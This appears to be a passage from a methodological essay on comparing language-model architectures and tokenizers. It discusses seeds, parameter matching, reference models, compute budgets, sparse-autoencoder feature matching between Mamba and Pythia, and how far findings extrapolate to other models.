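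Merrill and colleagues describe only one run per architecture and size, with no repeats using other seeds. They measured the loss at five points in each run, lowering the learning rate to zero before each measurement, so the 35 measurements per architecture come from only seven runs. Some results also look like noise. At 370 million parameters, removing the tracking extension worsened the hybrid's score from 0.799 to 0.828, but removing another component as well improved it to 0.795. Both changes are larger than the hybrid's lead over the transformer at 1 billion parameters.

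Unequal tuning probably does not explain the hybrid's success. The models were variations on Olmo 3, a transformer, so the shared settings are more likely to have suited the transformer. This makes Mamba-2's poor results harder to interpret, because different settings might have improved them.

Parameter counts are a larger concern. The researchers matched the number of layers, the number of heads and the width at each size, but not the number of parameters. The hybrid labelled 760M actually has 948 million. To account for this, they fitted a formula for the loss that includes the exact number of parameters $N$ and of training tokens $D$:

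$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

When they estimated all five constants separately for each architecture, the uncertainty was too large to tell the architectures apart. They then set both exponents to 0.22 for every architecture. This gave a $B$ of 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. If the other terms were equal, the transformer would need

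$$\left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22} \approx 1.8$$

times as many tokens to reach the same loss. But this depends on the assumption that the exponents are equal. Using the more flexible fit, the team estimates that the hybrid's loss would be about 0.04 lower in a training run of $10^{22}$ operations, with a 95% interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

The variants also help test explanations. On an artificial task that combines tracking a situation with looking up a value, removing the hybrid's tracking extension lowered accuracy to 57% in the hardest setting, while the full hybrid stayed nearly perfect. Removing the extension made little difference on ordinary text, so the added tracking ability probably doesn't explain the hybrid's better scores.

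### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

A tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, seems easier to isolate than a type of layer because it is separate from the rest of the network. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models, each with a different existing tokenizer. Each model had about a billion parameters, not counting the tables that represent tokens. The models had the same architecture, data sources and number of training steps. A token shared by two tokenizers started with the same representation in both models.

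Even in this experiment, Altıntaş and colleagues could not keep both the number of tokens and the amount of text equal across models. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens. That was 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5, which treats each byte as a token, and 471 gigabytes for Gemma 2's tokenizer. ByT5 would have needed nearly five times as many training steps to cover the same text. The researchers kept the number of tokens equal because the length of training strongly affects performance, and trained four models on equal amounts of text as a check.

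If the models are trained on the same number of tokens, the measured effect of a tokenizer includes the effect of training on more or less text, and if they are trained on the same amount of text, it includes the effect of extra or fewer steps. The vocabularies also ranged from 259 tokens to more than 256,000, and larger vocabularies need more parameters to represent them.

Some conclusions hold despite these differences. ByT5 was among the models least affected by changes such as typing errors and unusual characters, even though it was trained on the least text. Having less training text is unlikely to explain better performance. Smaller differences between models could be due to chance, because there was only one main run per tokenizer.

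In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 1.27-billion-parameter models with 54 tokenizers. To measure the effect of chance, they repeated the training with different seeds for five of the tokenizers. In all 31 languages, scores varied more between tokenizers than between seeds. But the rankings differed considerably between languages, and 16 of the 54 tokenizers came first in at least one, so a single ranking would hide much of the effect of tokenizer choice.

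### Dividing an effect with a reference model

Even a perfectly controlled comparison of two designs gives only the total effect of everything that differs between them. *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* (Antall and Saha, 2026) examines this problem using Amharic. Many Amharic words combine a consonant root with a vowel pattern. The root s-b-r, for example, appears in *säbbärä* ("he broke") and *säbari* ("breaker").

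A tokenizer can give each root its own token, so related words share a token. The usual alternative, byte-pair encoding (BPE), builds tokens from frequent sequences of characters. The root tokenizer also splits words into more pieces than BPE does. If the root tokenizer helps a model find names in a text, the reason could be the shared roots or the smaller pieces.

To separate these explanations, Antall and Saha built a reference tokenizer that splits words into the same number of pieces but gives each word a random root. If $S$ is a model's score, then

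$$S_{\text{root}} - S_{\text{BPE}} = (S_{\text{random}} - S_{\text{BPE}}) + (S_{\text{root}} - S_{\text{random}})$$

The first bracket is the effect of splitting words into finer pieces, and the second is the effect of grouping words by their real roots. A study that trains only the BPE and root models cannot calculate either.

Suppose the BPE model scores 60 and the root model scores 66. Each row of the table is consistent with those two scores.

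| Score of the reference model | Effect of finer pieces | Effect of real roots |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | +6 |
| 63 | +3 | +3 |
| 66 | +6 | 0 |
| 70 | +10 | −4 |

Training the reference model would help to choose between the rows, whereas more runs of the BPE and root models would only make the total of 6 more precise.

Antall and Saha ran the experiment in two separate implementations, with five seeds for each tokenizer. The results are in points of F1, an accuracy score from 0 to 100.

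| Effect | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Finer pieces | +4.25 | −3.39 |
| Real roots | +4.86 | +4.65 |
| Total | +9.11 | +1.25 |

The effect of the roots was nearly the same in both studies. The effect of finer pieces changed sign, and Antall and Saha could not identify why. In the second study, the total effect was too small to distinguish from zero, so a comparison without the reference model would have shown no clear benefit from either part.

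They also found that the result could reverse depending on how the measurement handled words that the tokenizer had split, since the model has to label whole words. In the first study, the three root tokenizers scored 0.5 to 2.5 points below BPE when the model used only the first piece of each word, but 7 to 9 points above it when the model averaged all the pieces.

The same method could test the mediation claim about retrieval. Suppose a transformer scores 80 on a retrieval test and a state-space model scores 60. The researcher trains a reference transformer whose heads can focus only as sharply as the state-space model does, and it scores 75. Reduced focus accounts for 5 of the 20 points, and the other differences between the architectures account for the remaining 15.

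The answer may depend on which architecture the researcher modifies. Suppose the researcher also trains the state-space model with sharper heads, and its score rises from 60 to 72. Focus now seems to account for 12 points instead of 5. Both figures can be correct, because sharper focus may help a state-space model more than a transformer. In that case, the researcher should report both instead of choosing one as the true share.

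A reference model is useful only if it changes the suspected cause. Antall and Saha's random roots preserve the vocabulary, the number of tokens per word and the number of parameters. A limit on focus might also make training less stable, and the researcher would have to check for this before interpreting the 5 points.

### Spending a fixed budget

With a fixed amount of compute, a researcher can train more seeds, more variants or larger models. Each serves a different claim.

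| Claim | Best use of additional compute |
|---|---|
| The feature has an effect at this size | More seeds for both designs |
| A particular part of the feature causes the effect | More variants, including a reference model |
| The effect also occurs in larger models | Matched pairs at several larger sizes |

The cost of a run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. If the researcher increases both together, a model ten times as large costs a hundred times as much. One run at 1 billion parameters therefore costs the same as 100 runs at 100 million, and the budget could go as follows:

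1. **Find a suitable size.** Use about 7 of the 100 units for trial runs, to find the smallest size at which the behaviour and the mechanism appear. If neither appears in any model the researcher can afford to repeat, small runs cannot test the claim. Suppose that both appear at 100 million parameters.
2. **Test whether there is an effect.** Train five seeds of each design at that size, for 10 units. If the results overlap heavily, train more seeds before trying anything else.
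3. **Test the explanation.** If the designs clearly differ, train five seeds each of three variants, for 15 units. One could match the number of parameters, another could use separately tuned settings, and the third could be a reference model.
4. **Test larger sizes.** Train one pair at 300 million parameters for 18 units and another at 500 million for 50. Single runs are acceptable here if the gap is much larger than the variation between seeds at 100 million, though that variation may itself change with size.

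This uses all 100 units. Spending them on a single billion-parameter model would not even pay for a comparison.

Researchers can train more models by making each one smaller or training it on less data. Antall and Saha needed repeated runs and several controls, so they mostly used models with 1 to 2 million parameters, and all their training took about ten hours on one processor. Meister and colleagues wanted to compare many designs, so they trained each model on only 9.2 billion tokens. Their 54 main models together used about 500 billion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for the 14 TokSuite models. To save more compute, they estimated the variation between seeds from five tokenizers and applied it to all 54 models, which assumes that the others are about equally stable.

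The researcher should also decide in advance how to handle failed runs. One of Antall and Saha's runs with an existing pretrained model failed completely, and including it would have created a false effect of 13.5 points. Excluding failures is reasonable when the claim is about models that train successfully. But if one architecture fails more often than the other, the failures are part of its effect, and the researcher should report how many there were.

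## Judging a finished comparison and how far it extends

Most readers see a comparison only after it is finished, when it is too late to add training runs or choose other models. They can still work out which conclusion the evidence supports, and it is often narrower than the one in the abstract.

### A checklist and a table of standards

The order of these questions matters, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant.

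1. Is the claim about one model, an architecture or a whole class of models? If the wording leaves this open, judge it as a claim about the models studied.
2. Did the researchers measure both models in the same way, and do they know what result chance alone would give? If not, neither a similarity nor a difference means much.
3. How much do the results change when researchers repeat the analysis on the same model? A gap no larger than this is not evidence that the models differ.
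4. How much do the results change between training runs of the same architecture? If nobody knows, the claim can cover these models but not their architectures.
5. What else differs between the models? Any difference that could produce the result belongs in the conclusion, unless the researchers have removed, measured or bounded it.
6. Did anyone change the suspected cause? If not, the evidence shows only that two things occur together.
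7. Did the researchers choose the outcome and any cut-offs before seeing the results? If not, the findings are hypotheses to test on new data.
8. Does the conclusion cover models or tasks outside the study? If so, it needs separate evidence.

| Claim | Least evidence it needs | What to claim without it |
|---|---|---|
| Two models differ internally | The same analysis of both, and a gap larger than the variation between repeats | One analysis gave different results |
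| A component causes a behaviour in one model | An intervention on the component, with similar random components as a control | The component is active when the behaviour occurs |
| An architectural feature causes a mechanism | Three training runs per design on the same data if the results do not overlap, and more if they do | These models differ in both architecture and mechanism |
| The feature changes behaviour through the mechanism | Repeated runs showing the feature's effect on both, and an experiment that changes the mechanism alone | The feature affects the mechanism and the behaviour |
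| The claim holds for a class of models | Matched pairs from several families with separate origins | The claim holds for the families tested |
| An unexamined model has the mechanism | Good evidence from another model, and a check of the new one where it is most likely to differ | The new model may have the mechanism |

These are minimums. For example, three runs that all show a mechanism do not establish that most runs would.

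### Matching the features of Mamba and Pythia

Many items on the checklist apply to a recent study of two small models. The study uses sparse autoencoders, which resemble crosscoders but learn a separate dictionary of features for each model.

Nagaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, looked for features that the state-space model Mamba-130m has and the transformer Pythia-70m lacks. They ran both models on 10 million tokens of English Wikipedia and recorded the activity near the middle of each. The autoencoders had 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. A feature counted as active on a token if its value was above zero. For each Mamba feature $m$, they found the Pythia feature $p$ with the highest Jaccard similarity:

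$$J(m,p) = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which both are active}}{\text{number of tokens on which at least one is active}}$$

Each feature's best match scored between 0.234 and 0.412. Nagaraj and colleagues called a feature "aligned" if that score was above 0.35, and 12,285 features (99.98%) met this threshold. Two others scored between 0.28 and 0.35, and one scored below 0.25. They conclude that the choice between attention and a recurrent state may have a negligible effect on a model's core understanding of meaning.

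Nagaraj and colleagues also examined the three exceptions. One responds to the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles, and another to slashes in web addresses. They suggest that such features trigger resets of Mamba's state. The third responds to several unrelated things, including slashes, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in a Spanish film title. Its closest match in Pythia responds only to the line break after a time in a table. They suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine kinds of formatting that Pythia can keep separate.

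### How close a match of 0.35 is

If two features are each active on 1,000 tokens, a similarity of 0.35 means they share about 519 of them. At 0.412, the highest score in the study, they would share 583. The paper's description of the models' internal geometries as "virtually identical" is therefore much too strong.

Even 0.35 could be the result of chance. If two unrelated features are each active on a fraction $f$ of tokens, their expected similarity is about

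$$\frac{f}{2-f}$$

A score of 0.35 would be a strong match for features active on 1% of tokens, where chance alone would give 0.005, but no better than chance for features active on 52% of tokens. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to produce features that are rarely active, but a poorly trained one may not, and this study counts even the faintest activity. Nagaraj and colleagues do not report how often their features were active.

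The study that matched Mamba's features to another model's took its cut-offs from the data and had no chance baseline, as its authors acknowledge. They suggest building one from random pairs of features. That baseline would be too low, because each Mamba feature is matched to the best of 32,768 candidates, and the best of that many will score higher by chance than a random pair. A better baseline would come from shifting one model's activity along the text, so that it no longer lines up with the other's, and repeating the whole search.

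The cut-offs also determine which features count as exceptions. The "External links" feature scored 0.3415, so a cut-off of 0.34 would have classified it as "aligned".

### What a second seed would have shown

The researchers did not compare Pythia-70m with a second Pythia-70m trained from another seed, so their published figures are compatible with two interpretations. If the best matches between the two Pythias also ranged from 0.23 to 0.41, Mamba would be about as similar to Pythia as another Pythia is, which would be good evidence for the researchers' conclusion. If the second Pythia scored around 0.8, the same Mamba results would point to a large difference between Mamba and Pythia.

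Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) had already run this kind of control in *Towards Universality* on a closer pair of models, Mamba-130m and Pythia-160M. Both models were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and use the same tokenizer. The autoencoders had 24,576 features for every layer of each model. For each Pythia feature, they found the feature elsewhere whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens.

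| Source of the matching features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A second autoencoder trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba-130m | 0.74 |

Training a second autoencoder on the same model lowers the average to 0.81. Changing the model's seed lowers it by another 0.05, and switching to Mamba by only 0.02 more. This is much better evidence that the two architectures learn similar features, although it comes from one Mamba run and two Pythia runs.

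The 0.02 figure is not a reliable estimate of architecture's effect. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so the search had twice as many Mamba features to choose from, which would tend to raise Mamba's score. Wang and colleagues also found that the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to single tokens. Matches for more complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, so a high average is weaker evidence about the features most likely to depend on architecture.

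Repeating the autoencoder training would also have tested the three exceptions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order. Only 42% of the features in one had a counterpart in the other. When they compared nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Nagaraj and colleagues trained a more stable type of autoencoder for Mamba, so a smaller share of its features may lack counterparts. But a little instability would be enough to produce three exceptions among 12,288 features.

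The exceptions are also typical of features that fail to reappear. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that unstable features have little individual effect on the model and respond mostly to rare surface patterns in the text. Headings and slashes in web addresses are patterns of this kind. A feature that seems to belong to one model may be a product of the tool, as with the crosscoder errors that Minder and colleagues found.

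### Rewriting the conclusion

The two models and their autoencoders also differ in many other ways.

| Residual difference | Mamba-130m | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 130 million | 70 million |
| Layers | 24 | 6 |
| Width | 768 | 512 |
| Training text | The Pile | The Pile with duplicates removed |
| Layer examined | 13th of 24 | 4th of 6 |
| Features in the autoencoder | 12,288 | 32,768 |
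| Source of the autoencoder | Trained for the study | Already public |

Nagaraj and colleagues describe both layers as midpoints, but their software numbers layers from zero, so the layers are 54% and 67% of the way through the models. Pythia-160M would have been a closer match than Pythia-70M in size, depth and width.

They consider the unequal dictionaries their most significant limitation and explain how these could distort both findings. Pythia's larger dictionary makes matches easier to find because it offers more possible partners. Mamba's smaller one could force unrelated patterns into one feature, whatever the architecture. They argue that the mixture in Mamba's third exception is too orderly to be a result of dictionary size, because it is confined to formatting, but accept that this argument is only qualitative. It also rests on a single pair of features, and they reasonably call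 the finding "hypothesis-generating".

No experiment in the study changed a feature, so the idea that some features reset Mamba's state is also untested. A researcher could remove the "External links" feature and check whether Mamba then carries more information from one article into the next.

A conclusion that fits the evidence would be:

On Wikipedia text, every feature found in one layer of Mamba-130m had a partner in Pythia-70m with a similarity between 0.23 and 0.41. The similarity that chance or a second training run would produce is unknown, and the models differ in size, depth, training text and autoencoder as well as architecture. The result therefore does not show whether the two architectures learn the same features.

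The paper's abstract calls its support for shared features "preliminary", but the conclusion says that the findings "establish" that training data universally constrain what both kinds of model represent.

In Verma's grading, this would be a "boundary" comparison, the weakest grade, because the measuring tool changed along with the architecture.

### Nineteen models and a repeated token

A study can show how models differ without identifying the cause. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) gave nineteen models the same token twice and recorded each model's top prediction for the next token. The main comparison used 3,355 words and symbols that are single tokens in every model. For each pair of models, the study counted how often their predictions agreed on inputs where neither model predicted another repetition.

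Twelve of the nineteen models had at least one other model from the same family in the study. For ten of these twelve, the most similar model came from the same family, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Models from the same family were also more alike than models from different families that shared a tokenizer.

The four recurrent models, from the Mamba and RWKV families, resembled each other more than they resembled the transformers. When Vera Zúñiga left out each model's most common prediction, accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 90%. The idea that recurrent models cluster also came from these same four models, and the hybrid model that would have tested it failed to load. Vera Zúñiga says that the design "separates neither architecture nor training schedule nor hyperparameters".

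The study still provides the reference points that the Mamba and Pythia comparison lacked. The table shows how often other models agreed with Pythia-410M.

| Compared with Pythia-410M | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The same model at a different numerical precision | 71% |
| Pythia-410M trained on text without duplicates | 64% |
| GPT-Neo-125M, another transformer | 39% |
| Mamba-370M | 35% |
| RWKV-4-430M | 34% |

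The two Pythia models agree 64% of the time, far above the 14% expected from random predictions of similarly common tokens. In the table, most of the drop in agreement occurs between one transformer family and another. The recurrent models are only 4 or 5 points lower than GPT-Neo, so comparing only Pythia and Mamba would have made architecture seem far more important.

The resemblance within families is another reason to count models by family, not one by one.

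Vera Zúñiga also describes in detail a measure that failed. Vera Zúñiga originally planned to compare which tokens each model would keep repeating, but about 83% of the variation in that measure came from how many such tokens a model had, not which ones. The measure identified the right family for only seven of the twelve models. Because Vera Zúñiga had set the measures and the criteria for failure in advance, readers can see that the successful measure was the second one tried, not the best of many.

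### Extending a finding to an unexamined model

Researchers usually want to apply their findings to other models, including some that do not exist yet. The simplest approach is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that this makes it easiest to extrapolate to the models researchers know least about.

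It would be safer to confirm that the new model works in the same way, but a researcher who had fully confirmed this would no longer need the original study. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. His solution, comparative process tracing, has two steps:

1. Work out the mechanism in the case that is easier to study.
2. Compare it with the new case only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ in a way that matters.

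Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes cancer in rats but not, as far as tests showed, in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too (Khosrowi 2019, *Extrapolation of causal effects*). Researchers could not ethically run an experiment on people, so they compared how the three species process the poison. The first stage was similar in all three. At the second stage, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Rats were therefore the better guide to humans.

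The same approach can work for a neural network. Wang and colleagues traced how Mamba-130m continues a repeated sequence, predicting B after "A B ... A". In layer 17, a short convolution combines information about A and B at the token after B. The layer's state then carries this information forward to the second A, where the model uses it to predict B.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a much larger Mamba model does the same. The gathering stage is a likely place for a difference, because a deeper model could combine A and B in an earlier layer and store the result at B. The researcher can find the layer whose state matters most, then replace that layer's input at the token after B with the input from a prompt containing a different B. If the model becomes much less likely to predict B, the finding probably extends. If the replacement has no effect there but a large effect at B,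 the larger model gathers the pair differently.

Steel recommends checking late stages that any effect has to pass through, because earlier differences matter only if they show up there. In a pure Mamba model, the states are such a stage, since information from far back in the text has no other route. But replacing all of them would disrupt the prediction however the model had gathered the pair, so the researcher has to examine what the states contain and when that information arrived. In a hybrid, the states are not a bottleneck because attention layers provide another route.

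*Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) argues that Steel does not escape the circle. According to the paper, the rat study was redundant because researchers had to study human metabolism to show that it resembled that of rats. The paper also doubts that researchers can be sure of having found every relevant mechanism. For example, certain heart drugs were supposed to prevent sudden death by reducing extra heartbeats, but they had another effect that doctors did not know about. In a trial, 4.5% of patients taking one of two such drugs died of heart rhythm problems or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those taking a placebo.

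The redundancy objection is weaker for neural networks. Finding a mechanism from scratch may take months, while checking one stage of a known mechanism may take an afternoon, so the first study saves work even if the second would be enough on its own. Unknown mechanisms are still a concern because a new model may have a backup that the old one lacked, so the researcher should also measure the effect on the model's final answer.

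Howick and colleagues accept that knowing a mechanism can at least give reason to doubt an extrapolation. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail elderly people have weaker livers, so doctors should have suspected a problem. Similarly, a mechanism that relies on a short convolution may not carry over to a design without one.

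Khosrowi distinguishes between finding out whether a possible cause produced a possible effect, when researchers have observed both in the new case, and predicting an effect before anyone has introduced the cause. He argues that Steel's method helps much less with prediction. For example, a researcher can check the heads of a released state-space model that retrieves badly. But a company deciding whether to build a large hybrid has no heads to check, so small versions of the planned design are the best available evidence.

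### What comparison is good for

The political scientists Dan Slater and Daniel Ziblatt defend controlled comparison as a way of extending findings. They hold that an argument from a few countries gains external validity if it is stated in general terms and also helps to explain countries outside the original study. A researcher who explains retrieval in Llama and then finds that the explanation fits an unrelated transformer could defend its external validity in the same way.

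Seawright agrees that researchers often use comparison like this, but doubts that external validity is the right term. If a theory is correct for one case, results from another cannot make it false. Two cases can also share every step of a causal pathway but have very different outcomes because the effects differ in size. Qualitative researchers have trouble measuring effect sizes, but this is easier in neural networks, where researchers can measure them by ablation.

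Seawright thinks comparing a few cases is a poor way to establish causes, because the cases would need to have the same outcome without the treatment, but values it for three other purposes.

One use of comparing a few models is to improve concepts and measurements. For example, Xu's comparison of Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE showed that "name-mover head" can mean a head that attends to the right name or one that the model needs for its answer, and that these are not always the same head.

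Comparing models can also show how common a causal capacity is. The finding that a few attention heads do most of the retrieval in Llama is a complete result about Llama, but it becomes more useful if researchers find such heads in many other models.

The third purpose is to develop theories of moderation, which explain why the same cause has different effects in different cases. Seawright's example is Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier's study of how eight Latin American countries brought labour unions into legal politics. They first investigated the effects within each country, then compared countries to explain why the effects differed. Interpretability researchers could do the same with previous-token heads. Removing these heads made Pythia much worse at identifying indirect objects but made OLMoE better at it, and nobody has yet explained the difference.

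Trott proposes a similar goal for the whole field, which is to build a typology of models, like a family tree in biology, that predicts which models will share a mechanism and in what respects. For instance, it might predict that models with short convolutions gather a pair at the token after the pair, while transformers gather it at the pair's second item. Researchers could test such a prediction on each newly released model.
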